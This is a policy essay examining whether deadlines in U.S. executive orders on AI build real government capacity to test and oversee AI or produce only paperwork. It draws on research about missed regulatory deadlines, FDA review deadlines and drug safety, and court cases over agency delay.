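# Do deadlines in executive orders build AI safety capacity or only formal compliance?

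## What executive mandates are, and how to tell capacity from completed paperwork

An executive mandate is an instruction to government agencies, issued by a president, a prime minister or a central executive office without a new law. The best-known American kind is the executive order, a signed and numbered directive from the president to the executive branch. Since 2019, presidents of both parties have used executive orders to set federal policy on artificial intelligence (AI). Many of the tasks in these orders have deadlines, commonly 30 to 365 days away. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, lists 94 current AI requirements that applied across the government or affected all of it. They came from five laws, six executive orders and three guidance documents.

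Most of these tasks end in a visible product, such as a report, a strategy, a set of guidelines or an appointment. Completing them doesn't necessarily leave a government better able to test and oversee AI, which is much harder to check than whether the product exists.

### How an executive order works

No statute defines executive orders in general, and the Constitution does not mention them. Presidents have issued them since George Washington, who in one of the earliest asked his department heads to report "a clear account" of their affairs. *Executive Orders* (Richards 2021), a Congressional Research Service report, explains that an order has the force of law only if it rests on the president's own constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated. In 1952 the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's seizure of most of the country's steel mills because neither kind of power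 authorized it.

An executive order binds executive branch officials. It reaches a private company only where the president or an agency already has legal power over it, or where the company chooses to cooperate.

Draft orders normally pass through the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that prepares the president's budget and oversees agencies. OMB circulates the text to the affected agencies, often for three or more rounds of comment, before Justice Department lawyers review it and the president signs. The agencies that must meet a deadline have therefore often had a chance to argue about it, but presidents can legally skip this process and have done so for important orders.

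The tasks in executive orders follow a formula. Under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which the Federal Register printed as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the Secretary of War "shall prioritize" the cyber defence of his department's systems within 30 days "of the date of this order". The deadline runs from the date of the order, one official leads, and "shall" makes the task compulsory. The verb after "shall" matters as much as the date because it affects whether outsiders can check that the task was done. They can check whether a secretary published a directive, but they could not have known on day 31 whether this one had prioritised anything. Some tasks also name several leaders and other officials they must consult, which makes it harder to say afterwards who was late.

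OMB often turns such sentences into working instructions. *Office of Management and Budget (OMB)* (Riccard, Brass and Schwemle, 2023) describes how some presidents require OMB, in the order itself, to monitor the order, and how OMB then sends memoranda to agency heads. A May 2020 order on regulatory relief left OMB to set due dates, and OMB issued its memorandum three weeks later. The office is small (the equivalent of 448 full-time staff in 2022), but it has power over agencies that few other offices have. It releases the money Congress has appropriated in legally binding instalments, and it can withhold an instalment until the agency takes a specified action.

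President Trump signed Executive Order 14179 on AI on 23 January 2025. OMB followed on 3 April with memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Executive Office of the President, 2025). The memorandum gave every agency head 60 days to name a chief AI officer and gave the major departments and agencies 180 days to publish an AI strategy. Most agencies' deadlines therefore came from OMB and started to run only when it issued the memorandum.

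Executive orders do not lapse when a president leaves office, but a successor can revoke them with a signature. In 1992 the first President Bush required most federal contractors to post a notice telling workers that they need not join a union. Clinton revoked that order in 1993, the second President Bush restored the requirement in 2001, and Obama revoked it again in 2009.

### Two closing clauses that weaken a due date

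Presidents end their orders with a few standard sentences. Executive Order 14409 includes them, and an unrelated presidential memorandum reproduced on the website Lewik has nearly the same wording. Two of these sentences directly affect how much force a deadline has.

One provision makes the whole order "subject to the availability of appropriations", so agencies must carry it out with money Congress has already provided. The president cannot add to that money. *Congress's Power Over Appropriations*, a Congressional Research Service report, explains that the Antideficiency Act forbids agencies to commit or spend more than their budget authority, and that Congress also limits their ability to move funds between purposes. According to a GAO decision, *Antideficiency Act* (2009), officials who violate the act risk suspension or dismissal and in some cases a fine of up to $5,000, up to two years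 in prison, or both. Executive Order 14409 contains no penalty for officials who miss its deadlines.

An agency with a new task and no new money has few options. It can borrow people from other work, ask Congress for money and wait, or choose the cheapest product that meets the order's wording. A document that existing staff can write in four months is nearly always cheaper than a laboratory. This is probably the simplest reason to expect short deadlines to produce documents, even when everyone acts in good faith.

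The other clause denies that the order creates any right "enforceable at law or in equity by any party against the United States", so a safety group, a company or a citizen cannot sue merely because an agency missed the president's deadline. Richards notes that lawsuits over executive orders usually challenge what an agency did to carry out the order, arguing that it broke a statute. Such a suit can stop an agency that has gone too far, but it does little about one that has done nothing unless Congress has also put the deadline into law. Pressure to meet an executive deadline has to come from the White House and OMB, or from embarrassment.

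### Capacity, and what can pass for it

Capacity is a government's lasting ability to test or oversee AI systems. An agency needs staff who can run an evaluation and judge the result, and yearly funding for them and their computing. It needs tests that measure what officials want to know. Its testers need access to the models, and for dangerous capabilities they need it early enough to matter. The agency also needs a legal power, or at least a standing agreement, so that it can demand information and somebody can act on a bad result. Finally, its findings have to change decisions, for example by stopping a purchase or delaying a release. An agency can easily have some of these parts without the others.

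If one part is missing, the others may be of little use. Good testers without access can study only what companies have already published. A laboratory with testers and access but no authority can report an alarming result but can't stop the product's release.

An agency can meet a requirement to appoint an official without adding capacity. OMB's 2025 memorandum gives agencies 60 days to name a chief AI officer, and an agency head may choose an existing official, such as the chief information officer. The appointee must have significant AI expertise and, in the larger agencies, senior rank, so the choice may be a good one, but filling the role this way adds no staff.

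Symbolic compliance means meeting a requirement in form while the work behind it goes on unchanged. The classic account, *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977), argues that many organisations adopt offices, programmes and procedures because society expects them to. Conforming brings legitimacy and resources whether or not the work improves. Where outsiders cannot easily judge the output (schools, research units and government bureaucracies were among the cases), organisations let their daily work diverge from their official structure, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Their goals come to describe activities rather than results: "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients." Performance figures become hard to find, and inspection becomes ceremonial.

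Staff in decoupled organizations often work hard to make things come out right, and Meyer and Rowan thought that a show of mutual confidence might be the most reasonable way to get that effort. They were not accusing anyone of fraud. Their argument is a good reason to look for decoupling after a deadline, particularly in a field where few outsiders can judge a test report. But they reasoned from examples and did not measure how common decoupling is.

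Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that a gap between means and ends had become more common and more consequential. In this gap, people follow a rule faithfully but it does not produce the intended result. Scholars had mostly studied the gap between policy and practice, where a rule exists but nobody follows it. The means–ends gap matters for AI because an agency could run every required test on every model and still learn little, if the tests do not predict how the models behave in use. Bromley and Powell expected that as organisations tried to monitor activities whose link to results was unclear, their internal structures would grow more complex, reform would never end, and resources would be diverted from core goals. Researchers on corporate responsibility have since taken up the distinction, and *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling*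 (2024) urges scholars to study what companies' programmes do for society and the environment, as well as whether the companies carry them out.

### Four questions to ask of any output

Suppose a president gives a standards agency 180 days to publish guidance on testing AI models for dangerous capabilities. This example and the details that follow are invented.

*Did the agency complete the task, and can outsiders see that it did?* On day 176 the agency posts a competent forty-page document. Anyone can read it and check the date, so the answer is yes. If the president had asked for a confidential report instead, the public would have had to rely on officials' word or on auditors, and officials do not always agree to meet auditors. When GAO reviewed federal AI requirements in 2024 and 2025, officials at OMB and the White House science office declined to meet its staff, although the science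 office sent written comments.

*Did anyone use it in a decision?* After two years, no purchasing officer has turned down a model because of the guidance, and no developer has changed a release. Several agencies cite it in their own strategies, which is evidence that they know it exists. A decision that would have gone differently without the guidance would be far better evidence of capacity. Some uses are secret, particularly in national security, so a lack of public examples usually doesn't settle the question.

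*Does the agency pay anyone to keep the guidance up to date?* Four people on loan from other offices wrote it, and they returned to their jobs the week after it appeared. The agency has no budget for revising it. The text has not changed since day 176, and it becomes less useful each month as developers release models that act on their own for hours at a time, which its tests were not designed to cover.

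*Did it survive a change of government or leadership?* Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out that when President Trump revoked the 2023 AI order, the repeal did not itself deal with what agencies had already done under it. A separate order began the review of those inherited policies. So if a new president revokes the order in our invented example, the guidance may well stay online, but keeping a web page up takes almost no effort. The test is whether anybody still operates what the order produced, and in this example nobody did even before the election.

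The agency passed the question about completion and failed the other three, so a tracker that counts only completed tasks would record a success. The same tracker would count against an agency that published seven months late because it first hired testers and tried its methods on real models. That agency may still end up with a team, a budget, and a customer for its results.

### The case for deadlines

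Officials still have sensible reasons to want deadlines. Agencies always have more work than they can manage, and a deadline in a presidential order moves a task ahead of others that may be equally worthy but have no deadline. A junior official who needs data from another department or quick approval from a lawyer can also point to the order instead of relying on persuasion alone. She might even use the 180-day deadline to secure the first two posts of what later becomes a permanent team, in which case the rushed document was needed to get the team started.

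Dates also make delay visible, since a promise without a date can't be late. OMB had a named duty to issue guidance on how agencies acquire and use AI, so GAO could report in December 2023 that OMB had not done so, and that this held up other agencies that were required to plan how they would comply. GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, covering requirements in both laws and executive orders. But making the delay visible did not get the work done. By July 2025, three agencies had carried out four of the recommendations between them, and the other sixteen had yet to carry out theirs.

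## What studies of agency deadlines found before AI, 1987 to 2019

American agencies were missing deadlines long before they had to write AI guidance. Nearly all the research on missed deadlines concerns those that Congress sets by law for new regulations. An agency normally publishes a proposed rule and invites public comment, then later publishes a final rule, which binds people much as a statute does. Congress can set a deadline for either step.

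Abbott wrote about agency deadlines in 1987. *The Downside of Deadlines* (Carpenter and Grimmer 2009) cites that work on how widely Congress used deadlines and "hammers" to get quicker action. Hammers are provisions that take effect automatically if an agency is late. Later studies were mostly quantitative and relied mainly on the Unified Agenda, a list OMB publishes of the rules agencies are working on, with any legal deadline and the steps taken so far.

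### How often agencies meet their dates

The broadest count is Atherley's *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines* (2015), a study for the R Street Institute, a think tank. Atherley collected about 4,320 deadlines that Congress enacted between 1995 and 2014 and found usable records for 2,684. Agencies met 47.4% of those and missed more than 1,400. He scored the agencies leniently. Where a record lacked an exact date, he assumed one that favoured the agency, and he counted interim final rules, which take effect before public comment, as finished.

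A success rate below half partly reflects the dates Congress chose. Washington Monthly complained that even the best reporters treat missed deadlines as a measure of an agency's performance, although many of the dates are unrealistic and very little happens to an agency that misses one. Atherley's figures support the complaint. Agencies take an average of 500 to 600 days to turn a proposed rule into a final one, and a complex proposal can take years to prepare, yet Congress often demanded action within two years. In 2000, agencies met more than 70% of the 188 deadlines that fell due. In 2011, they met fewer than 35% of 180. Many of the 2011 deadlines came from the new health insurance law and the Dodd-Frank financial reforms, which required hundreds of complicated rules on ambitious schedules.

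Agencies did much better with deadlines set by courts than with those set by Congress, meeting nearly 80% of just under 600 court deadlines. The overall gap is somewhat misleading because more than 500 of the court deadlines fell on the Interior Department and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which also had the best records with Congress's deadlines, at 63% and 64.5% respectively. But even within the EPA, the rate was much higher for court deadlines, at nearly 90%.

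Officials may fear a judge more than a committee chairman. An agency also sometimes helps choose the date, which may make it easier to meet. In 1993 a union and the consumer group Public Citizen asked the federal workplace safety agency to limit exposure to hexavalent chromium, an industrial chemical that is dangerous to inhale. Little happened for nearly a decade. After a court ruled against the agency in 2002, the two sides agreed on a timetable that ran to February 2006, and the agency met both of its dates. Executive orders normally rule out lawsuits over their deadlines, so outsiders have no comparable way to force a late agency to adopt a new, more realistic schedule.

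### Whether a deadline speeds the work up

*Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008) compared rules that had deadlines with rules that had none, and found that deadlines generally sped up agencies' work, but only modestly. A count of missed deadlines cannot show this effect because it doesn't measure how long the work would have taken without a deadline. Congress also tended to set deadlines for the more important rules, so if important rules are slower for other reasons, a simple comparison would understate the effect.

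Agencies under a deadline also issued interim final rules more often. These save time, but the public can comment only after the rule takes effect, when officials are probably less willing to change it. Many courts excuse agencies from seeking comment first if a statute set the deadline. Gersen and O'Connell worried that agencies might therefore skip this step on purpose, since collecting and answering comments is slow and expensive.

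Statutory deadlines seemed to make no difference to how well the EPA kept to its schedule. Groseclose (1994), in *Reinventing the Regulatory Agenda*, tracked the agency's Clean Air Act rules through seven editions of its twice-yearly agenda, from October 1989 to October 1992. About 44% of the rules had a statutory deadline, and the EPA postponed and missed its planned dates for those rules about as often as for the rest. But the study covered one law at one agency, in years when Congress had just rewritten the act and given the air office a lot of new work.

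In *Regulatory Delay and Rulemaking Deadlines*, Lavertu and Yackee (2014) examined ten years of proposed federal rules. When a rule had a statutory deadline, the agency was more likely to announce a target date for finishing it and more likely to finish it, but also more likely to miss the target. A plausible reason for the missed targets is that officials who must publish a date choose one that appears to comply with the law, whether or not they believe they can meet it.

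Congress can't count on getting a rule, even when it requires one. *From Legislation to Regulation* (Yackee and Yackee, 2016) identified 390 laws passed between 1947 and 1987 that gave the Interior Department new power to make rules, then searched for rules the department had proposed under them by 1990. Only 41% of the laws led to a final rule. The share was 63% for laws that said the Secretary "shall" issue a rule and 36% for laws that merely allowed one. The verb that presidents use in their orders therefore matters. But more than a third of the laws that required a rule led to no final rule, and having more time made little difference, since the share that did was still only 67% among those passed by 1980.

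Yackee and Yackee also report that a deadline raised the chances of a rule. That finding rests on little data, because only 27 of the 390 laws had a deadline, all from 1967 or later. They checked whether a rule existed but did not judge whether it was the rule Congress had wanted.

### Drugs approved just before the deadline

The quality of a drug approval is easier to judge than that of a regulation, because a mistake may eventually show up in patients. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and in exchange the agency has promised quick decisions. By 2008 it was promising to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or within six for drugs it classed as priorities. KFF Health News reported in *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* (2008) that average review times had fallen from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001. No law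 required the FDA to meet the deadline in any particular case, so in that respect it was more like a deadline set by a president than an ordinary statutory one.

A March 2008 study by Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn in the *New England Journal of Medicine* found that 14% of drugs the FDA had approved shortly before its review deadline later had a severe safety problem, against 3% of other drugs. A problem counted as severe if the drug left the market or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind a label can carry.

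The FDA replied almost immediately that it could not reproduce the numbers. FDA official Douglas Throckmorton said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the due date, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. If he was right, approval near the deadline was normal and could hardly identify riskier drugs.

Carpenter conceded that his team had left out four or five black box warnings, but said the FDA's own records had also missed many. He released his raw data with a 151-page memo. KFF Health News gave the new figures in *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* (2008). Of 88 drugs approved near the deadline between 1993 and 2005, 15% had a severe problem, compared with 5% of 226 others. The revised figures put the risk for drugs approved near the deadline at three times that of the others, down from nearly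 five times.

These percentages represent about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so reclassifying a few drugs could change the result substantially, as the correction showed. In the corrected data, only 28% of approvals came near the deadline, which is hard to reconcile with Throckmorton's "vast majority". The two sides had probably classified the approvals differently.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) examined more outcomes in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. They again found that decisions piled up before the deadline and that drugs approved just before it had more safety problems later, measured by market withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. They also examined the FDA's advisory committees, the panels of outside experts it consults on difficult drugs. Their data suggested that deadlines harmed the last stage of deliberation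 and made the agency worse at communicating risks.

These findings don't quite prove that haste caused the harm. Difficult drugs take longer to review, so they are more likely to be still under review as the deadline approaches, and they may also be more dangerous. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li found that approvals around the world surge in December, at the end of each month and before major national holidays, even where no formal target falls on those dates. The drugs approved in these surges had more adverse effects afterwards, including hospitalizations and deaths, and the pattern was strongest for the drugs that regulators had rushed most. This is harder to explain by the difficulty of the drugs, because an approaching holiday doesn't make a drug more dangerous. Together, the studies are good evidence that hurried review leads to some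 bad decisions, though the size of the effect remains uncertain.

### Why decisions bunch, and why the last checks suffer

Suppose a review team has ten months to decide on a drug. It starts with the chemistry and the trial results. Towards the end, it sends questions to the company, holds a meeting of outside experts and works out the wording of the warnings. If reviewing the trial results takes three weeks longer than planned, the team has three fewer weeks for these later steps, because the due date doesn't move.

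A team that still has a doubt in the final week can ask for more data and miss the deadline, or decide now. Everyone will know if the team is late, but if the doubt proves justified, people will learn of it years later and may never connect it with that week. So some cases that needed another month get decided just before the deadline, along with cases that were ready. When many cases are due together, senior staff also have less time for each.

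Carpenter and Grimmer put this into mathematical form. Their regulator does not know how good a product is, but starts with a rough estimate whose uncertainty, measured as a variance, is *s*. Evidence arrives continuously with some noise, σ². After time *t* the remaining uncertainty is

V(t) = 1 / (1/s + t/σ²)

If, as a hypothetical example, *s* is 1 and σ² is 10, with time in months, the variance falls from 1 at the start to 0.5 after ten months and 0.33 after twenty. A regulator who stops at ten months therefore has a variance 50% higher than one who waits for twenty. Harmful events arrive separately and at random, and a short review gives rare ones less time to appear.

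In Carpenter and Grimmer's model, a regulator approves a product once its running estimate of the product, adjusted for any signs of danger, passes a threshold. The threshold depends on how much the regulator would learn by waiting and on the value of approving now. Carpenter and Grimmer then add a bonus for meeting a deadline (a penalty for missing it has the same effect). The bonus leads the regulator to approve some products it would otherwise have kept reviewing, so reviews get shorter on average and the regulator approves more products that should have failed. The rate of these errors can rise exponentially as the bonus grows.

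Deadlines can also make review times more variable, even while the average falls. This may be because there is no longer a bonus for finishing a case once it has missed its deadline, so it can take much longer.

The regulator in this model is perfectly rational and pays attention throughout, so a reward for being on time is enough to produce the extra errors, without laziness or bad faith. Carpenter and Grimmer did not model bargaining between the agency and the politicians who set the deadline, though a real agency might bargain for an extension.

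Managers can reduce the bunching. Frakes and Wasserman (2024), in *Deadlines Versus Continuous Incentives*, studied the US patent office, where examiners had to meet a quota every two weeks. In 2011 the office added bonuses that depended on how long applications had been waiting, measured daily. Examiners then spread their work almost evenly over time, average waiting times fell substantially, and the examinations were no less accurate. This remedy suits an office with a steady stream of similar cases, which might include a team that tests one AI model after another. It is much less useful for an official who must write a single report in 180 days.

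### What gives way, and under which conditions

An agency that can't do everything on time may deliver late, deliver something thinner, or take people from work that has no due date.

Bertelli and Doherty (2019), in *Setting the Regulatory Agenda*, treat lateness as a management problem. Managers have to choose which rules to push forward within the limits of political feasibility and agency capacity. They tested this account on every distinct rule with a statutory deadline that the Unified Agenda listed from 1995 to 2012. Bertelli and Doherty also distinguish political time from administrative time. A six-month delay may matter little to the people drafting a rule but a great deal to a party facing an election in five months.

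*A Race for the Regs* (MacDonald and McGrath 2019) found that between 1995 and 2014, Congress was more likely to set deadlines when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency. Agencies also finished rules faster in those periods, and deadlines sped them up further. A majority that expects to lose power wants its rules finished while it can still supervise them. Potter describes how officials also slow down or hurry their own rules for strategic reasons. The same agency may therefore treat two equally demanding deadlines differently, depending on who is in power and how long they are likely to stay.

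The evidence for thinner work comes from the economic analysis that agencies must write for major regulations. *Presidential Priorities, Congressional Control, and the Quality of Regulatory Analysis*, an article in *Public Choice*, used quality scores for these analyses to compare two groups of interim final rules with other regulations that had economic effects above $100 million a year. One group dealt with homeland security under George W. Bush, and the other carried out Obama's health insurance law. Both groups had significantly weaker analysis than the other regulations. The article attributes this to the combination of a president's signature priority and a very tight statutory deadline, and finds that neither was enough alone.

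A president's AI order usually meets both conditions, since its tasks are priorities by definition and many are due within months. But the article covered deadlines set by Congress and measured only one kind of document, so it supports little more than a suspicion that agencies will cut analysis when they hurry to carry out an AI order.

Third, Gersen and O'Connell argue that an agency with limited resources will move them from tasks without deadlines to tasks with them. This shift is almost unavoidable, but it is the hardest response to observe because nobody records a task as late if it never had a deadline. Whether the shift does harm depends on what the staff were doing before. The public gains if a deadline for an AI strategy draws people away from a redundant newsletter, but if they were building tests, the agency may lose some of the capacity that the strategy is supposed to promote.

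### From Congress's deadlines to the president's

Researchers have paid much less attention to the deadlines that presidents set. In recent law reviews, Wu (2025) writes about statutory deadlines, and Mastrodimos (2023) cites cases in which courts held agencies to a deadline. Applying the older findings to executive orders on AI therefore takes some care.

A regulation has to go through public comment and may have to survive a lawsuit, whereas AI orders often ask for a report, a plan or guidance. Those are easier to finish, so Atherley's 47% is probably too pessimistic a forecast for them. Yackee and Yackee excluded such tasks, so a law that asked the Interior Department only for a report to Congress did not enter their data.

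Presidents and Congress also have different powers over agencies. A president can dismiss most agency heads and have OMB press them to meet a deadline. Congress can do neither, but it can give an agency money and new legal powers along with the deadline. The FDA's review deadlines came with fees that paid for about half of the $680 million it planned to spend on reviewing new drugs in 2008, so its faster reviews are poor evidence of what a deadline can do by itself. An agency that gets a short deadline from the president and no new money lacks that support, and even with it the FDA seems to have let some quality slip.

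The larger gap is that hardly any of these studies measured whether deadlines changed an agency's capacity. They recorded whether and when an agency acted, and sometimes how good its decision was. Bertelli and Doherty include capacity, but as something an agency already has that helps determine whether it will be late. To learn whether deadlines build capacity, a researcher would have to compare an agency's staff, budget and methods before the deadline with those some years after it.

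The requirement that agencies publish a regulatory agenda comes closer to the question, because it began with an executive order and Groseclose looked at what the agency produced. In 1978 President Carter ordered agencies to publish an agenda of significant regulations twice a year to give the public fair warning. Congress put a version of the requirement into law in 1980 and added that agencies must give an approximate schedule. Reagan revoked Carter's order in 1981 but extended the agenda to more rules. Like recent AI orders, his order included a statement that it gave no one a right to sue.

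The EPA kept publishing its agendas, but the dates in them were unreliable. It missed 86% of its own projected dates for proposed rules, by almost five months on average. It also revised more than 80% of its dates for final rules, even though those rules were closer to completion and their dates should have been easier to predict. The agency called the dates "honest estimates" and warned readers not to treat them as commitments. Groseclose thought that the agenda had become a "bureaucratic ritual" and that the public, Congress and the agency itself could not use it to hold anyone responsible for delay. The agendas were a fairly clear case of symbolic compliance, and they outlasted the order that started them, partly because of a statute.

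The agenda proved useful to researchers, although Carter had not ordered it with them in mind. Along with their unreliable forecasts, agencies recorded which rules had legal deadlines and when they actually acted. Atherley, Bertelli and Doherty, and MacDonald and McGrath used those records in their studies.

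## When a missed deadline can be taken to court

When a federal agency misses a deadline set by Congress, people harmed by its inaction can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the general statute on how federal agencies make decisions. The court "shall" then "compel agency action unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". This remedy is almost no help in enforcing a deadline set by an executive order.

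### What a court can order

The main limits come from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004). Environmental groups wanted the Bureau of Land Management to stop off-road vehicles from damaging land in Utah that might become protected wilderness. A statute required the bureau to keep the land suitable for protection. The justices unanimously ruled against the groups, holding that a court can compel only a discrete action, such as issuing a rule or a licence, and only if the law requires it. The bureau had to preserve the land but could choose how, and judges who enforced such a broad goal would have to supervise its daily work.

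Even a plaintiff who wins gets only an order on when the agency must act. The justices cited a 1996 law that gave the Federal Communications Commission six months to write rules on connecting telephone networks. A court could have ordered the commission to issue the rules promptly, but could not have told it what to put in them.

The exact verb in the statute can decide a case. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the Interior Department began to review its environmental procedures for offshore drilling, then took no further action for more than six years. Under the law, agencies "shall continue to review" their procedures, and a court held that this did not oblige the department to finish the review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay*.

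If Congress has set no date, an agency need only act within a reasonable time. Most courts judge this using six factors from TRAC, a 1984 decision by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Judges ask whether the agency's pace follows a "rule of reason", and they look at any timetable Congress has indicated. They tolerate less delay where health is at stake than where only money is. They also consider what other work would suffer if the agency hurried, and whom the delay harms. They can find a delay unreasonable without finding bad faith.

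These factors give judges a lot of discretion. In TRAC, the court excused a five-year delay over whether AT&T owed its customers refunds, mainly because the commission promised to move quickly. A year earlier, the same court found that three years was too long to wait for a rule protecting workers from ethylene oxide, a dangerous gas, and gave the workplace safety agency 30 days to propose one.

A lawsuit over a missed deadline is easier to win when Congress set the deadline, though courts disagree about how much easier. The Tenth Circuit, which covers several western states, holds that the word "shall" in the act requires judges to order a late agency to do what Congress required. The Ninth Circuit, which includes California, takes the same approach. The D.C. Circuit still weighs the six factors and sometimes refuses to issue such an order.

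### Hammers

Congress can make a lawsuit unnecessary by attaching a "hammer" to a deadline, a consequence that takes effect without a judge if the agency misses it. A 1984 law banned certain ways of disposing of hazardous waste unless the EPA acted in time. Under a 1990 law on food labels, the FDA's proposed rules would become final if it had not finished the final version within 24 months. Another law withheld part of some transport offices' budgets until they issued a rule.

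Hammers seem to work better than plain deadlines, but they have the side effects one would expect from the research on drug approvals. The Congressional Research Service cites a case study in which agency staff met the deadlines but neglected other duties, left decisions to junior colleagues and arguably had too little time to settle some of the science.

### A lawsuit over food safety rules

In January 2011 President Obama signed the Food Safety Modernization Act, which told the FDA to write rules in seven areas, from farm hygiene to the deliberate contamination of food. Congress wanted proposed or final rules in all seven within 18 months. By August 2012 the FDA had published none, and two advocacy groups, the Center for Food Safety and the Center for Environmental Health, sued.

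The government's defence was mostly about staff. The U.S. Department of Justice told the court in its *Notice of Motion and Motion to Dismiss and for Summary Judgment* (2012) that several hundred FDA employees had spent some or all of their time on the law, in six teams with about 20 working groups, but that the rules needed the same few economists, lawyers and subject experts. The FDA had therefore split the work into two waves and started with the rules it thought would do most for public health.

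In April 2013, Judge Phyllis Hamilton of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled against the agency in *Center for Food Safety v. Hamburg*. She held that the TRAC factors did not apply because Congress had set the dates, which left the court nothing to balance. But she accepted that badly considered rules would not make food safer. She told the two sides to propose a timetable together, warning that "any decision by the court will necessarily be arbitrary".

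In June Hamilton set the dates herself, with all the final rules due by 30 June 2015. Food Safety's *FSMA Rule Promulgation Marches On, But Final Deadlines Remain Uncertain* (2013) reports that the FDA then asked for more time on two rules. It wanted until the second half of 2017 for the one on deliberate contamination, which had no precedent, because it feared that a rushed version would strike the wrong balance and be easy to challenge. Hamilton refused. In a passage that the Center for Food Safety published, she wrote that she sympathised with the FDA, but that "the dispute here is between the FDA and Congress".

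The case went to the Ninth Circuit, and the parties settled in February 2014. *New Schedule Set for Issuance of FSMA Rules* (Carvajal, 2014) lists the new dates, which ran from August 2015 to May 2016. The FDA could get more time if the plaintiffs agreed or if it showed the judge good cause, including how the delay would affect public health.

The FDA largely kept to this schedule, issuing the first two rules in September 2015 and the last, on deliberate contamination, in May 2016. That last rule came almost four years after Congress's deadline, but more than a year earlier than the FDA had said it could manage. The agency had a reason to be pessimistic in its forecast, so the lawsuit may have saved less time than this suggests.

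The work the suit created is harder to separate from the work the law required, because most of those several hundred employees would have worked on the rules anyway. The suit added 18 months of motions and negotiations, and required a deputy commissioner to write sworn statements explaining the delay. It brought the FDA no money. The Congressional Research Service's *Implementation of the FDA Food Safety Modernization Act (FSMA, P.L. 111-353)* reports that the FDA said it needed at least $400 million a year more than its 2012 budget to carry out the law in full. Congress added nearly $300 million in total over six years. In 2014 the agency had about 3,700 people working on food, compared with the 5,000 the law had authorised.

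The FDA also had to rewrite parts of four rules in 2014 after farmers and members of Congress objected. The court's timetable probably wasn't the main reason, since the FDA had started these four rules first and had published two of them before Hamilton ruled.

GAO's *Food Safety* (2026) found that, 15 years after the law passed, the FDA had issued nine rules and completed 41 of the 46 requirements GAO examined. But the FDA had not met the law's inspection targets since fiscal year 2018, and it had no process for finding out whether the rules were preventing illness. Officials told GAO they had put carrying out the rules ahead of assessing them. The FDA has also proposed moving the deadline for companies to comply with a later rule on tracing contaminated food from January 2026 to July 2028, according to the National Law Review. The lawsuit got the first seven rules published, but it did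 not give the FDA more inspectors or a way to tell whether the rules worked.

### Who ends up setting the priorities

Critics of deadline suits object that the suits let whoever sues decide what an agency does next. The D.C. Circuit accepted a version of this argument in 1991. Barr Laboratories, a drug company, had complained that the FDA repeatedly missed a 180-day deadline for deciding generic drug applications. The FDA was behind on all such applications, and the court saw no benefit in moving Barr to the "head of the queue" when every other company would move back a place.

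Such suits can determine much of an agency's schedule. Mastrodimos cites a GAO count of 141 suits, involving 1,441 species, between 2005 and 2015 over missed deadlines for protecting endangered species. In another of her examples, a judge considering new deadlines for the EPA noted that two courts had already set deadlines for its rules on 33 categories of pollution sources.

Defenders can answer, as Hamilton did, that Congress chose the priorities when it wrote the dates, and that agencies meet most of the deadlines courts set. The first argument is good for the seven food rules, because Congress had singled out each of them. It is weaker where Congress has set more deadlines than an agency can meet, since the plaintiffs then choose among them. The food safety law called for more than 50 regulations, guidelines and studies, and the 2012 suit covered none of the five requirements that GAO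 found unfinished in 2026. That doesn't prove the suit delayed them, but FDA officials gave "competing priorities" as one of their reasons.

### Why executive deadlines are different

In the food safety suit, the advocacy groups also claimed that OMB had broken Executive Order 12866 of 1993, which gives it 90 days to review an agency's draft rule. The FDA had sent OMB its first drafts in November 2011, but the public did not see a proposed rule until January 2013.

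The U.S. Department of Justice replied that no one could enforce the order in court because of the disclaimer in its closing section, which is much like the one in recent AI orders. The department cited a series of decisions in which courts had refused to enforce similar orders. It added that the FDA itself had asked for an extension, and that the order sets no limit on such extensions. The groups agreed to drop OMB from the case, so Hamilton never ruled on whether the order could be enforced. The FDA therefore had to answer in court for a delay that OMB had partly caused.

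A plaintiff can't avoid the clause by calling the delay unlawful under the Administrative Procedure Act, because the act covers only duties imposed by law. Mastrodimos notes that the president is not an "agency" under the act and that lawsuits over presidential deadlines are very rare. Many tasks in AI orders would probably fail the Supreme Court's test even if a statute contained them. An instruction to "prioritize" cyber defence within 30 days, for example, doesn't specify a single action that a judge could order.

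Congress can change this by putting the same duty and date into a statute. A plaintiff can then rely on the statute, and the order's disclaimer no longer matters. The duty must still be discrete, and the plaintiff must show some harm from the delay, which may be difficult when the missing item is an internal plan. Agencies can also bind themselves, since most courts enforce deadlines that agencies write into their own regulations.

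Courts can also step in when an agency moves too fast. People outside government can challenge a final rule's procedure or reasoning, whatever the order behind it says. In September 2020 President Trump ordered the health secretary to take immediate steps to tie what Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, pays for certain drugs to lower prices abroad. The Medicare agency issued a rule in November without first asking for comments, and planned to start on 1 January 2021. The agency argued that the pandemic made the matter too urgent for comments, but in *California Life Sciences Association v. CMS* a federal judge in San Francisco disagreed and blocked the rule in the last days of December. The agency withdrew the rule a year later.

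An agency can't count on judges to be more lenient because it rushed to meet a deadline. Wu searched federal appeals decisions up to March 2024 for cases that mentioned both a statutory deadline and the usual test of an agency's reasoning. Only two of the 103 cases suggested that judges might make this allowance. The risk of losing in court gives agencies a reason to take care with binding rules, but it matters much less for the reports, plans and guidance that AI orders usually request, which outsiders can seldom challenge.

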